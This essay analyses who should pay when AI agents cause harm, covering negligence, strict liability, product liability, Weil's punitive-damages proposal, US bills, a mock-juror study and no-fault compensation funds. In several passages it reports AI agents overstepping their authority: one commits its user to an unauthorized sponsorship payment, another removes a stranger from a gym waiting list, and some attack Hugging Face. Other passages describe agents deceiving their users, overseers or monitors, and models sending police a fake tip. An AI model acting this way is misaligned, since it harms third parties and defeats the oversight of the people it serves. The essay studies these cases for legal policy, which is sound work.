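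But a court applying negligence has to work out which precautions were worthwhile and whether the studio took them. Some are almost impossible to check afterward. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, and the studio's equivalent might be how carefully somebody reread the agent's instructions. Strict liability encourages these precautions too, because the studio pays less when it has fewer accidents.

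The rules also differ in how often they lead people to do something risky. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, pointed out that a careful driver who never has to pay for accidents will go for a drive on a whim, even though every extra mile puts pedestrians at risk. The studio has the same reason to run its agent too often. Suppose each extra clean-up in a month is worth less to it than the one before:

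| Clean-up | Worth to the studio | Backup plus remaining expected loss | Studio runs it under negligence | Studio runs it under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $40 | $7 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | $15 | $7 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | $6 | $7 | Yes | No |
| Fourth | $3 | $7 | No | No |

Under negligence, the studio counts only the $5 backup, so it runs the third clean-up even though the total cost exceeds the benefit. Strict liability adds the other $2 to its costs. A company that sold clean-ups to other businesses would add the $2 to its price, and its customers would buy fewer.

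Courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. That requirement would matter for AI agents, because an activity that became common would stop qualifying for strict liability just as the total harm from it was growing.

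### An insurer, a missing owner and a surprise

Suppose the studio's insurer pays the photographer in full. This poses little problem for Weinrib and Coleman, because the studio owes the money and the insurer pays on its behalf, as a friend might pay someone's debt. It is harder to reconcile with civil recourse, since the photographer may deal only with the insurer's lawyers and settle before anyone from the studio has to answer her.

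Whether liability still deters insured studios depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If it charges strictly liable studios $2 a clean-up when they make backups and $20 when they don't, a studio still gains by spending $5 on a backup. If the insurer can't tell them apart and charges everyone $6, a backup saves the studio nothing. The photographer gets her $2,000 either way, so a defender of corrective justice could be satisfied with an insurance scheme that an economist would consider a failure.

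Suppose the agent belongs to someone who rented a server under a false name. That person may owe the photographer $2,000, but she can't collect it, and on Weinrib's view she can't make the hosting company pay merely because it is rich and easy to find. Courts sometimes relax this principle when there are only a few suspects. If two hunters carelessly shoot toward a third and one pellet hits him, most common-law courts outside the UK hold both liable unless one can prove the pellet wasn't his. A court could treat two careless operators similarly if their agents were both on the server when the folder disappeared, but it couldn't extend that liability to every operator in the world.

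Under the civil recourse argument, the photographer has a power to sue, but she can't use it because she can't name the operator. The argument therefore seems to support requiring operators to register their agents.

Economists can offer more here because they can place liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If checking a customer's identity costs the hosting company $1 an account and prevents $4 of expected harm, making the company pay for harm caused by its untraceable customers gives it a reason to check. Coleman objects that such a duty to pay makes sense only as a means of reducing accidents, since whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply may not be responsible for the wrong. The economic approach also gives the photographer no compensation if nobody could have prevented the loss at a reasonable cost, because making somebody pay would then prevent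 nothing.

Harm that nobody could have foreseen is the worst case for her. Suppose the agent has safely cleaned thousands of servers, but halfway through one job, another company's software renames every folder, which nobody had reason to expect. The studio took reasonable care, so Weinrib, Coleman and Zipursky would find no negligent wrong. Posner would find no reason to make the studio pay either, because if no worthwhile precaution would have prevented the accident, a payment only moves money from one party to another.

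Strict liability could still prevent some harm. The studio may know that agents occasionally do things nobody expected, even if it can't predict what. If it has to pay for the harm these surprises cause, it has a reason to use agents less and to put off using new ones until other people have tested them. This works only if the studio or its insurer can estimate roughly how often surprises happen and how bad they are.

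### If the agent cannot do wrong

Corrective justice seems to require a wrong, and it isn't clear that an AI agent can commit one. According to Weinrib, a defendant must have acted, which means outwardly expressing an inner purpose rather than merely moving. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that current law treats AI as property that has no duties. The law treats animals similarly, so someone harmed by a dog sues its owner.

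The main obstacle to holding an AI agent liable is that it may have no legal duties, not that it may have no guilty mind. In a famous English case, a farmer learned that his haystack might catch fire and tried to make it safer, but made things worse, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable, because it judged him by what a reasonable person would have done. A court could judge an agent's conduct by a similar standard without deciding whether it has a mind. But the farmer was liable because he owed his neighbour a duty of care. An agent without duties would be like the haystack, which caused damage but couldn't be liable for it.

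Usually, some human will have been careless. Mukherjee and Chang suggest using an agent's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict results for foresight, and its safety features for care. If the studio's agent could easily have worked out that the folder belonged to someone else, but nobody had made it check, that would count against whoever built or deployed it. This approach may reveal carelessness that the agent's independence would otherwise hide, but it can't establish wrongdoing where everyone was careful.

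Even if everyone was careful, one could argue that running an agent is wrong unless the operator pays for the damage it does. Gardner recognizes a class of transactions, outside ordinary accident law, that become wrongful only if nobody corrects them. The ship's owner in Duluth seems to have been in a similar position, since the crew were right to keep the ship tied up, but the owner would have been wrong not to pay for the damage to the dock. The comparison is imperfect because the crew knowingly let the ship damage the dock in order to save the ship, while the studio gained nothing from deleting the folder.

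The legal scholar Gregory Keating argues instead that an enterprise should pay for the injuries its activities characteristically cause, including unavoidable ones. Some California courts once took this approach to products. In a leading case, a person injured by an exploding cola bottle won damages without evidence of negligent manufacture. Keating's argument is attractive for agents, because their operators choose to run them and get most of the benefit. But it depends on who should fairly bear the costs of a risky business, and it might support a fund paid for by all operators just as well as a payment from this studio. So when nobody was careless, the reason to compensate the photographer seems to be that others should share the loss, not that someone must correct a wrong.

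### If only prevention matters

Deterrence theorists have the opposite difficulty. They can easily explain why the studio should pay, but not why the photographer should get the money. A fine of $2,000 would have the same effect on the studio. Paying her can also do some harm, since a victim who expects full compensation has less reason to protect her work. A court can refuse compensation to photographers who keep no backup of their own, but this doesn't give a photographer with a backup any reason to store less on shared servers. Shavell shows that no liability rule based only on how careful the two sides were can lead both to do the right amount of a risky activity. He notes that both would if injurers paid the state and victims bore their own losses.

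Posner answers that the money gives victims a reason to sue, much as a reward encourages people to report crimes. Without it, a careless studio might never face a claim. But a reward doesn't have to match the loss. If suing costs the photographer $300 and she is sure to win, $350 would be enough, and the state could keep the other $1,650. If she had lost only $100, she would still need more than $300 to make suing worthwhile.

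Victims also aren't always the ones who discover the harm. Anthropic, for example, found harm by searching its own test runs. Rewarding companies for searching their records might therefore sometimes prevent more harm than rewarding victims.

An economist could reply that compensation also works as insurance, which most people value because they would rather not risk a large loss. That is a good reason to pay the photographer, but it doesn't depend on who harmed her, and she could insure her own files. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought lawsuits were a very inefficient way to compensate people because so much of the money is spent arguing about fault.

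Weinrib and Coleman object that economists give one reason for the studio to pay somebody and a separate reason for the photographer to receive money from somebody. If the state kept the whole $2,000, she would surely feel that it had taken something of hers. Economists can predict her complaint, but they find it hard to explain why she would be right.

### Whether a payment leaves anything to object to

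Suppose the studio urgently needs disk space and deletes the photographer's folder on purpose. It gains $3,000 and pays her $2,000, which fully makes up for her loss. If prevention matters only because harm is costly, there is nothing to object to, since the studio is $1,000 better off and she is no worse off. Unless she was unreachable, an economist might say that the studio should have asked first, and unless the figure is right, might doubt that a court can measure her loss so accurately.

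On the corrective view, the wrong remains after the payment. Gardner argues that breaking a duty and then making up for it never fully equals doing one's duty, because some of the reasons for the duty can no longer be satisfied. The photographer can redo her pictures, but she can't get back the choice of whether to give them up. Gardner rejects efficient breach for this reason, and he doesn't think a larger award would make up the difference. The studio therefore still has reason for regret, even after it has paid everything it usefully can.

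So two judges could order the same $2,000 payment and disagree about whether the studio may delete another folder next month on the same terms. A judge who believed only in deterrence would have no reason to stop it, but one who believed in corrective justice could forbid the deletion with an injunction, because paying for the first folder gave the studio no right to delete the second.

Corrective justice gives weaker protection against accidental harm. A studio that makes backups isn't negligent, so under a negligence rule it can impose $2 of expected loss on strangers with every clean-up and pay nothing. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for those losses. People who object to selling permission to harm might object even more to a negligence rule, which gives that permission for free.

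### Combining the theories

Many legal scholars accept both purposes. Gary Schwartz defended a mixture in 1997, and Calabresi treated justice as a limit on what the law may do to cut costs. Gardner also counts deterrence as part of the point of accident law, but he insists that any complete explanation must include corrective justice. He adds that a law meant to secure repair should be judged partly by whether it succeeds. If fear of lawsuits led studios to delete their agents' logs, and fewer victims got paid as a result, the law would be failing by the standard of corrective justice itself.

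Weinrib thinks the two purposes can't be combined, because deterrence brings in reasons that apply to only one of the parties. This is a fair objection to using deterrence to decide what the photographer can claim, but a much weaker one to using it elsewhere in the law. If half of all victims never find out who deleted their files, deterrence requires each studio that gets caught to pay $4,000, while corrective justice entitles the photographer to $2,000. A court could award her $2,000 and the state could collect the rest as a fine. If the hosting company could cheaply identify its customers, legislators could require it to do so, or charge it for each account it failed to check, without claiming that it had deleted her folder.

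## Who should pay when an AI agent does the harm?

The design studio is the obvious party to charge for the photographer's folder because its agent deleted it, but the companies that built the agent may have been better able to stop it from deleting other people's files. The main liability rules make different parties pay, and each leaves some victims with nobody to claim from.

### Negligence

The photographer could sue the studio or the model's developer for negligence, but she would have to show what that party should have done differently, which may be impossible. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. Even a careful user would not have noticed. The victims would have to prove that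 the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the thefts, and perhaps nobody knows of one.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, also expects courts to ask narrow questions. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil thinks a court would ask whether an AI developer used well-established safety methods, but not whether it should have built such a capable system while those methods were still unreliable.

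The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI. He argues that it is flexible enough for models that people use for almost anything, and that it takes more account of the benefits a developer creates for others. Suppose a model does $100 million of good and $30 million of harm, but its developer can collect only $20 million of the benefit. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it would not release it. Weil answers that governments should subsidize the benefits directly instead of leaving victims to bear the harm. A subsidy of more than $10 million would work here, though a government would have to know roughly how much good the model does.

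### Product liability

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects in what they sell. In the United States, it isn't settled whether an AI model counts as a product. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one court has let claims about an AI system's design go forward without ruling on whether they are correct. The AI LEAD Act, a bill described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, would create a federal product liability claim for harm by AI systems. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products.

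The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by that date. If a country is late, victims generally can't use the directive itself against a private company.

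Under the directive, an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them. A company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI models, because developers often can't explain or predict what their models do.

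The directive also leaves out many of the losses that AI agents cause. It protects only human beings, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, but not data used for professional purposes. The photographer could not claim because the folder held paid work, though someone who lost recordings of their late father could. The stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list could not claim either, because the directive does not cover a missed class.

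A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of them. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 to make claims based on fault easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The photographer would now have to rely on her own country's law on damage caused by carelessness.

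### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already apply strict liability to some dangerous and uncommon activities, such as blasting with explosives. According to *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), an activity qualifies only if it is very risky even when people do it carefully. The week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argued that strict liability should apply to advanced AI because the technology creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

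Whether the rule applies depends on how a court describes the activity. Testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards reduced is quite like blasting, since few companies do it and a containment failure can hurt people far away. Tidying a studio's storage is neither unusual nor especially dangerous. The rule would therefore probably make developers pay for accidents in their riskiest tests, while the photographer would still have to prove negligence.

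Legislators could avoid this argument by making developers strictly liable for all harm by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Weil adds that judges would find strict liability easier to apply than negligence, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. They would still have to divide responsibility for the harm between the developer and a studio that gave its agent access to a shared server.

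### Vicarious liability and the agent's own duties

Vicarious liability would make the studio pay for its agent's wrongs even if the studio had been careful. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it (quoted in Willison, 2026). They were writing about a German ruling that made Google liable for errors in its AI-generated summaries. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their mistakes, so excusing it when software makes the same mistakes would reward it for replacing the writers.

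O'Keefe (2025) explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence or trespass. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so it cannot commit a tort for which its principal would be vicariously liable.

One solution is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, uses this test, although it makes developers pay rather than principals. To hold the developer liable, the victims of the phishing agent would have to show that its conduct would be a tort if a human had done it. They would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the thefts or could reasonably have foreseen them. For torts that depend on what a person knew or intended, the court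 would presume that the agent had the state of mind it would infer in a human who acted the same way, though the developer could try to rebut this.

O'Keefe thinks the comparison with humans will get harder. An agent may copy itself, hold hundreds of conversations at once or erase its own memory, and a jury could struggle to say whether a human who did these things would have broken the law. The comparison also fails for laws that apply only to AI agents, such as a requirement that they identify themselves as AI, because no human could break such a law.

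He therefore proposes that the law place real duties on agents without giving them rights. If the studio's agent had a duty to take care with other people's files, it would breach that duty by deleting a folder without checking whose it was. The studio would have to pay, so the agent would need no money of its own. Somebody would still have to decide how careful an agent must be. An agent that can check a folder's owner in a second should perhaps do so before every deletion, even if nobody would expect that of a human assistant. If the agent had been careful enough, the photographer would again have no claim.

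### How the human and the agent worked together

A user who approves every step seems more responsible for the result than one whose agent abandons the task and does something else. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) therefore proposes using the agent's log to sort cases by how the human and agent worked together, and borrowing a different rule for each type.

| How the human and the agent worked | Rule that Yao would borrow | Who is likely to pay |
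|---|---|---|
| The human controlled each step | Ordinary product liability | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| The human set a goal and the agent chose the means | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, if the agent could take risky steps without asking |
| The agent gave advice and the human acted on it | Professional negligence and misleading advice | The human, unless the system hid how unreliable its advice was |
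| The agent replaced the human's goal with another | An employee who goes off on private business | The developer, under strict product liability |

Yao's example of an agent that chose the wrong means comes from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organizers he couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Yao's view, the sponsorship still served Heyneman's goal, but a request for a speaking slot doesn't authorize a five-figure payment. Whoever let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a request for confirmation may be liable.

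The gym case seems to belong in the same row. Bird asked whether the agent could move him up the waiting list, and removing the person at the top served that goal. Yao would require developers to make agents ask before taking any step that is irreversible or affects a third party. Agents would also have to show how uncertain their advice is, check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If a log were missing, a court could hold that against the company that controlled it, which would help victims who can't otherwise find out what happened.

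The borrowed rules alone don't give a reason to make the developer pay, though. When a human contractor injures someone, or an employee does so while off on private business, the person who hired them usually doesn't pay, but the victim can sue whoever caused the injury. An AI agent can't be sued, so Yao relies instead on the developer's duty to build safe products. If the developer had built in a confirmation step and the studio had switched it off, the photographer might have to show that the studio was negligent after all.

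### Harms too large for anyone to pay

All these rules assume that the liable party can pay. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil points out that no plausible insurance policy would cover damages for a million deaths, which would come to $10 trillion at $10 million a death. If the disaster were bad enough, there might be no court to hear the case.

Like an agent that owns only $5,000, a developer that can't pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a system with a 0.2 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only 0.2 per cent of $50 billion, or $100 million. It would therefore skip a $500 million precaution, even one that would remove the risk.

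Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes to collect the missing money in smaller cases. His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can make a developer pay for a catastrophe after it happens.
2. A system that could cause one may first do a smaller harm that reveals the same danger.
3. In the smaller case, the court should estimate the risk of catastrophe that the developer took and add its expected cost as punitive damages, on top of compensation.
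4. Developers that expect such awards will reduce the risk beforehand.

His example is an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding participants, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers and from the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Punitive damages are then

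0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

or $20 million for each participant. A developer that expected to pay this would gladly spend $500 million to avoid it.

However, the $2 billion matches the risk only if the smaller harm is certain to happen. If one such release in ten led to a harm like the one in the trial, the punitive damages would add only $200 million to the developer's expected liability, so it would still skip the precaution. The court could multiply the award by ten, but the developer might be unable to pay much more than $2 billion. Weil concedes that his approach works badly when the smaller harms are unlikely. He also concedes that the cheapest way to prevent small harms might do little about large ones. For example, a developer could teach its system to behave well only in clinical trials.

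American law is another obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award many times the victim's loss. Weil's example gives each participant 200 times their loss. The Supreme Court did uphold a larger multiple in 1993, allowing $10 million in punitive damages in a case with $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in 2007 it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of Weil's catastrophe would be outside it. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of recklessness, as Weil wants, but they couldn't remove the limits the Supreme Court has drawn from the Constitution.

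The probability would also be largely guesswork. If the participants' expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and the developer's expert put it at 0.002 per cent, the jury would have to choose between $2 billion and $20 million. Weil replies that regulators need similar estimates to decide how strict to be, and that a jury knows more because it has seen how the system failed. This is a good reply to the view that regulation avoids the problem, but a regulator can require a safeguard that seems worthwhile under both estimates, while a jury has to settle on a figure.

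The largest awards would go to people who had already received full compensation, which is a reason, under corrective justice, to pay the punitive part to the state.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer or its investors to cover the risk could not release the model. This requirement would help cover harm by companies too small to pay even ordinary damages, but it is also hardest on them. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that differing state liability laws would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil answers that strict liability creates no compliance rules that could vary between states. That answer doesn't make insurance cheaper for small developers, but exempting them would encourage large companies to put their riskiest projects into small subsidiaries.

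Nguyen and colleagues note that a developer and the company deploying its model can agree by contract on how to share the cost of any harm. Users can negotiate too, or move to a competitor. But the photographer never dealt with any of these companies, so their contracts can only determine who bears the cost of compensating her.

Others would rely mainly on regulation. Ramakrishnan and two co-authors see liability as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil objects that regulators understand the technology less well than the companies do, and that a company has little reason to do more than the rules require. But he accepts that some dangers need regulation, including attacks by foreign governments that a private company can't keep out. Accident law also doesn't cover some harms, such as political disinformation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and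 AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports liability but rejects it as an argument against regulation, because he thinks liability will achieve little without suitable rules.

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three legal changes to hold AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. The Rhode Island bill was meant to address the systems' conduct, and punitive damages were meant to address the catastrophic risks.

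### American law in December 2026

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). After Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force demanded on 9 October that companies disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm".

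Taken literally, this would be stricter than any of the rules above, because it makes no exception for careful companies or unforeseeable harm. But it is a statement by a task force, not a law that a victim can use in court. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that the consequences of ignoring it are unspecified and reports that legal experts doubt existing laws are strong enough. The main federal hacking law, for instance, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted without instructions.

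Two proposals in Congress would change the law. One is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced around the start of October. It would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Before introducing it, Hawley said that companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Stanciuc says it covers developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The difference between these two standards could decide many cases, because recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, which is harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable care.

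Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act a few days later. Wu (2026) explains in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The photographer would therefore have a better chance under Trahan's draft than under the senators' bill, because deleting a folder by mistake isn't hacking.

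Neither proposal appears to have become law. On 2 December, Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) still found essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

For now, victims must rely mostly on state law. California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI acted on its own, but victims still have to prove the rest of their case. The lawsuits against OpenAI may show how far existing law reaches.

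### How jurors divide the blame

American juries often decide what percentage of the fault belongs to each party, which determines how much the victim receives. AI agents make the division harder because people may blame the agent, which can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to that blame in an online experiment where 199 people in the United States acted as jurors.

Each participant read two of four short cases. In one, an AI system deleted a man's data from a shared server that he managed, after he had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI. They then learned that an AI can't be legally at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned some rules about damages and could change their answers while a calculator showed how much each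 party would pay.

Each participant judged two cases, and about 36 per cent blamed the AI in at least one. Of the 389 usable answers, 97 gave the AI some of the fault. When participants had to reassign the AI's share, 71 of those 97 answers gave at least some of it to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the company that deployed the AI.

This figure partly reflects arithmetic. If a juror removes the AI and keeps everyone else's fault in the same proportions, the victim's and user's percentages rise along with the company's. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found extra blame on the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent).

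The answers of three participants who read about a leaked manuscript show how much this can matter. All three first gave 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 per cent to the company, 35 per cent to the user and 15 per cent to the AI. The table applies their second answers to a loss of $100,000, assuming the court reduces the damages by the victim's share of the fault.

| What the participant did with the AI's 15% | Victim / company / user | Victim receives if everyone pays | Victim receives if the user can't pay |
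|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Kept the others in proportion | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Moved blame to the victim and the user | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The last column applies only if each defendant owes just its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from either defendant, so the third participant's victim would receive $75,000 even if the user had no money. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this rule for companies and users that were careless with generative AI. The EU's directive has a similar rule for companies that are liable for the same defective product.

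The experiment found little sign that jurors would blame an innocent company just to make sure the victim gets paid. Some participants learned about rules under which a small change in assigned fault makes a large difference to the payout. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the threshold where the payout changed, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who hadn't learned about those rules. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to save the victim's claim, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

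The experiment may exaggerate how much blame moves, because real juries hear from lawyers and argue with each other, and verdict forms don't invite them to blame an AI and then take that option away. If real jurors do shift blame, joint and several liability would help only when the blame goes to a user who can't pay. In 23 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI, the blame went to the victim alone when that option was removed, which reduces the damages no matter how much money the defendants have.

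## What have no-fault funds done for victims and for safety?

Victims who claim from a no-fault fund don't risk having a jury reduce their compensation because it thinks they should have kept a backup. The largest funds have nothing to do with AI, but some have run for decades. Their records show how well victims do when they don't have to prove fault, and whether people take less care once nobody can sue them.

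| Scheme | Who pays in | Who can claim | Can victims still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's accident scheme | Employers, workers, vehicle owners and taxpayers | Anyone injured in New Zealand | Not for compensation |
| US workers' compensation | Employers, almost entirely | Employees hurt or made ill by their work | Usually not their employer |
| US vaccine programme | Vaccine makers, through a tax on doses | People injured by a listed vaccine | Yes, after going through the programme |
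| US countermeasures programme | Federal taxpayers | People seriously injured by a listed emergency treatment or vaccine | Only for wilful misconduct |
| US nuclear accident cover | Reactor owners | Members of the public harmed by an accident | Yes, but the law limits what reactor owners pay |

### Accidents in New Zealand

In 1974, New Zealand replaced most lawsuits over personal injury with a public scheme, now run by the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC). Someone who falls off a ladder at home has the same claim as someone hit by a careless driver. ACC's *Service Agreement 2025 26* puts the number of claims at more than two million a year, in a country of just over five million people. Most are for minor injuries. The money comes from five separate accounts that may not subsidize each other, so the levy on vehicles can't pay for accidents on building sites.

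ACC pays for treatment and rehabilitation. After the first week off work, it also pays 80 per cent of lost earnings, up to a maximum that rose to NZ$2,466.20 a week in July 2026 (Libatique, 2026, *ACC weekly compensation ceiling rises under new index review*). The law gives ACC 21 days to decide a straightforward claim and longer for a complicated one. If ACC misses the deadline, the claim counts as accepted.

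New Zealand's scheme pays regardless of fault, but it is less generous to people who fall ill than to people injured in accidents. Someone who loses a leg in a crash receives most of their former earnings, while someone who loses a leg to diabetes may have to rely on ordinary welfare benefits.

Some injured people also stay on the scheme for a long time. Insurance Business' *ACC's rehabilitation gains mask a growing levy risk* reports that in July 2026, 24,446 people had been receiving weekly payments for more than a year, above ACC's target of 23,000 to 23,500. Many of the newer cases are "sensitive claims", mostly for mental injury caused by sexual abuse. A court ruling in December 2023 widened eligibility for backdated payments, and sensitive claims added NZ$541 million to ACC's future costs in one year. A fund that promises decades of support can therefore owe much more than it planned,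 even when the number of new accidents stays the same.

### Injuries at work

American states began setting up workers' compensation in 1911. Employers agreed to pay for injuries at work whether or not they were at fault, and employees gave up the right to sue them. Employees can still sue others who contributed to the injury, such as the maker of a faulty machine, and in many states they can sue an employer who injured them on purpose.

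Murphy and Welch (2026), in *Workers’ Compensation*, report that workers’ compensation programmes covered nearly 150 million jobs in 2023 and paid $64.1 billion, almost half of it for medical care. Employers paid 98 cents for every $100 of wages, and benefits came to about 58 cents. Only part of the difference is overhead, because each year's premiums must also cover future treatment for that year's injuries.

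Payments can start quickly. In California, an insurer normally has to send the first disability payment within 14 days of learning that an injury has kept someone off work. If the insurer hasn't rejected the claim within 90 days, the law usually presumes the injury is covered.

But benefits typically replace only about two-thirds of wages, and most states pay nothing for the first few days. Murphy and Welch leave these uncompensated losses out of their totals and warn that their figures can't show whether benefits are adequate. Costs per $100 of wages have been falling, which could mean that workplaces are safer, that states are paying injured people less, or both.

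### Two programmes for vaccine injuries

The United States has two no-fault programmes for people injured by vaccines, and one has been far better for claimants than the other. Congress created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 because lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. It covers routine vaccines, such as those for measles and flu. The Health Resources and Services Administration, which helps run both programmes, explains that the money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents (HRSA, 2025). The tax is 75 cents on a flu shot and $2.25 on a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

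The fund pays medical expenses, lost wages, lawyers' fees and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. For a death, it pays $250,000. Claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong. If their injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. For other injuries, they must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused them.

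The countermeasures programme covers products for emergencies such as pandemics, including the COVID-19 vaccines. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by 1 June 2026 the programme had decided 8,004 claims, found 149 people eligible and paid 90 of them. A further 6,756 claims were still pending.

| | Vaccine programme | Countermeasures programme |
|---|---|---|
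| Time limit for an injury claim | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Who decides | A court official, with a right of appeal to judges | The health department, with no appeal to a court |
| Evidence needed | A listed injury, or proof that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause | A listed injury, or "compelling, reliable, valid" evidence of direct cause |
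| Lawyers' fees | Paid by the fund, if the claim was reasonable | Paid by the claimant |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Share of decided claims that succeeded | About 85% (June 2024 to November 2025) | 1.9% (2010 to June 2026) |

The 85 per cent figure comes from Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*. Some of the gap may reflect weaker medical claims, since millions of people received COVID-19 vaccines within a few months and many will have fallen ill soon afterward by coincidence. But of the 7,855 people the countermeasures programme turned down, it rejected only 1,682 because of the medical evidence. It rejected 2,673 for missing the deadline and 3,081 for not sending medical records, which a lawyer might have told them to send. Even among the claims it judged on the evidence, only about 8 per cent succeeded.

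The 85 per cent figure overstates how generous the older programme has been. According to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), the programme has decided 26,670 petitions since 1988 and compensated almost exactly half. It dismissed more than 4,300 in 2011 and 2012, after its court officials rejected the theory that vaccines cause autism. About 60 per cent of its awards are now settlements in which the government doesn't accept that the vaccine was to blame. The programme has probably paid some people whom vaccines didn't hurt, which may be justified to avoid leaving out actual victims.

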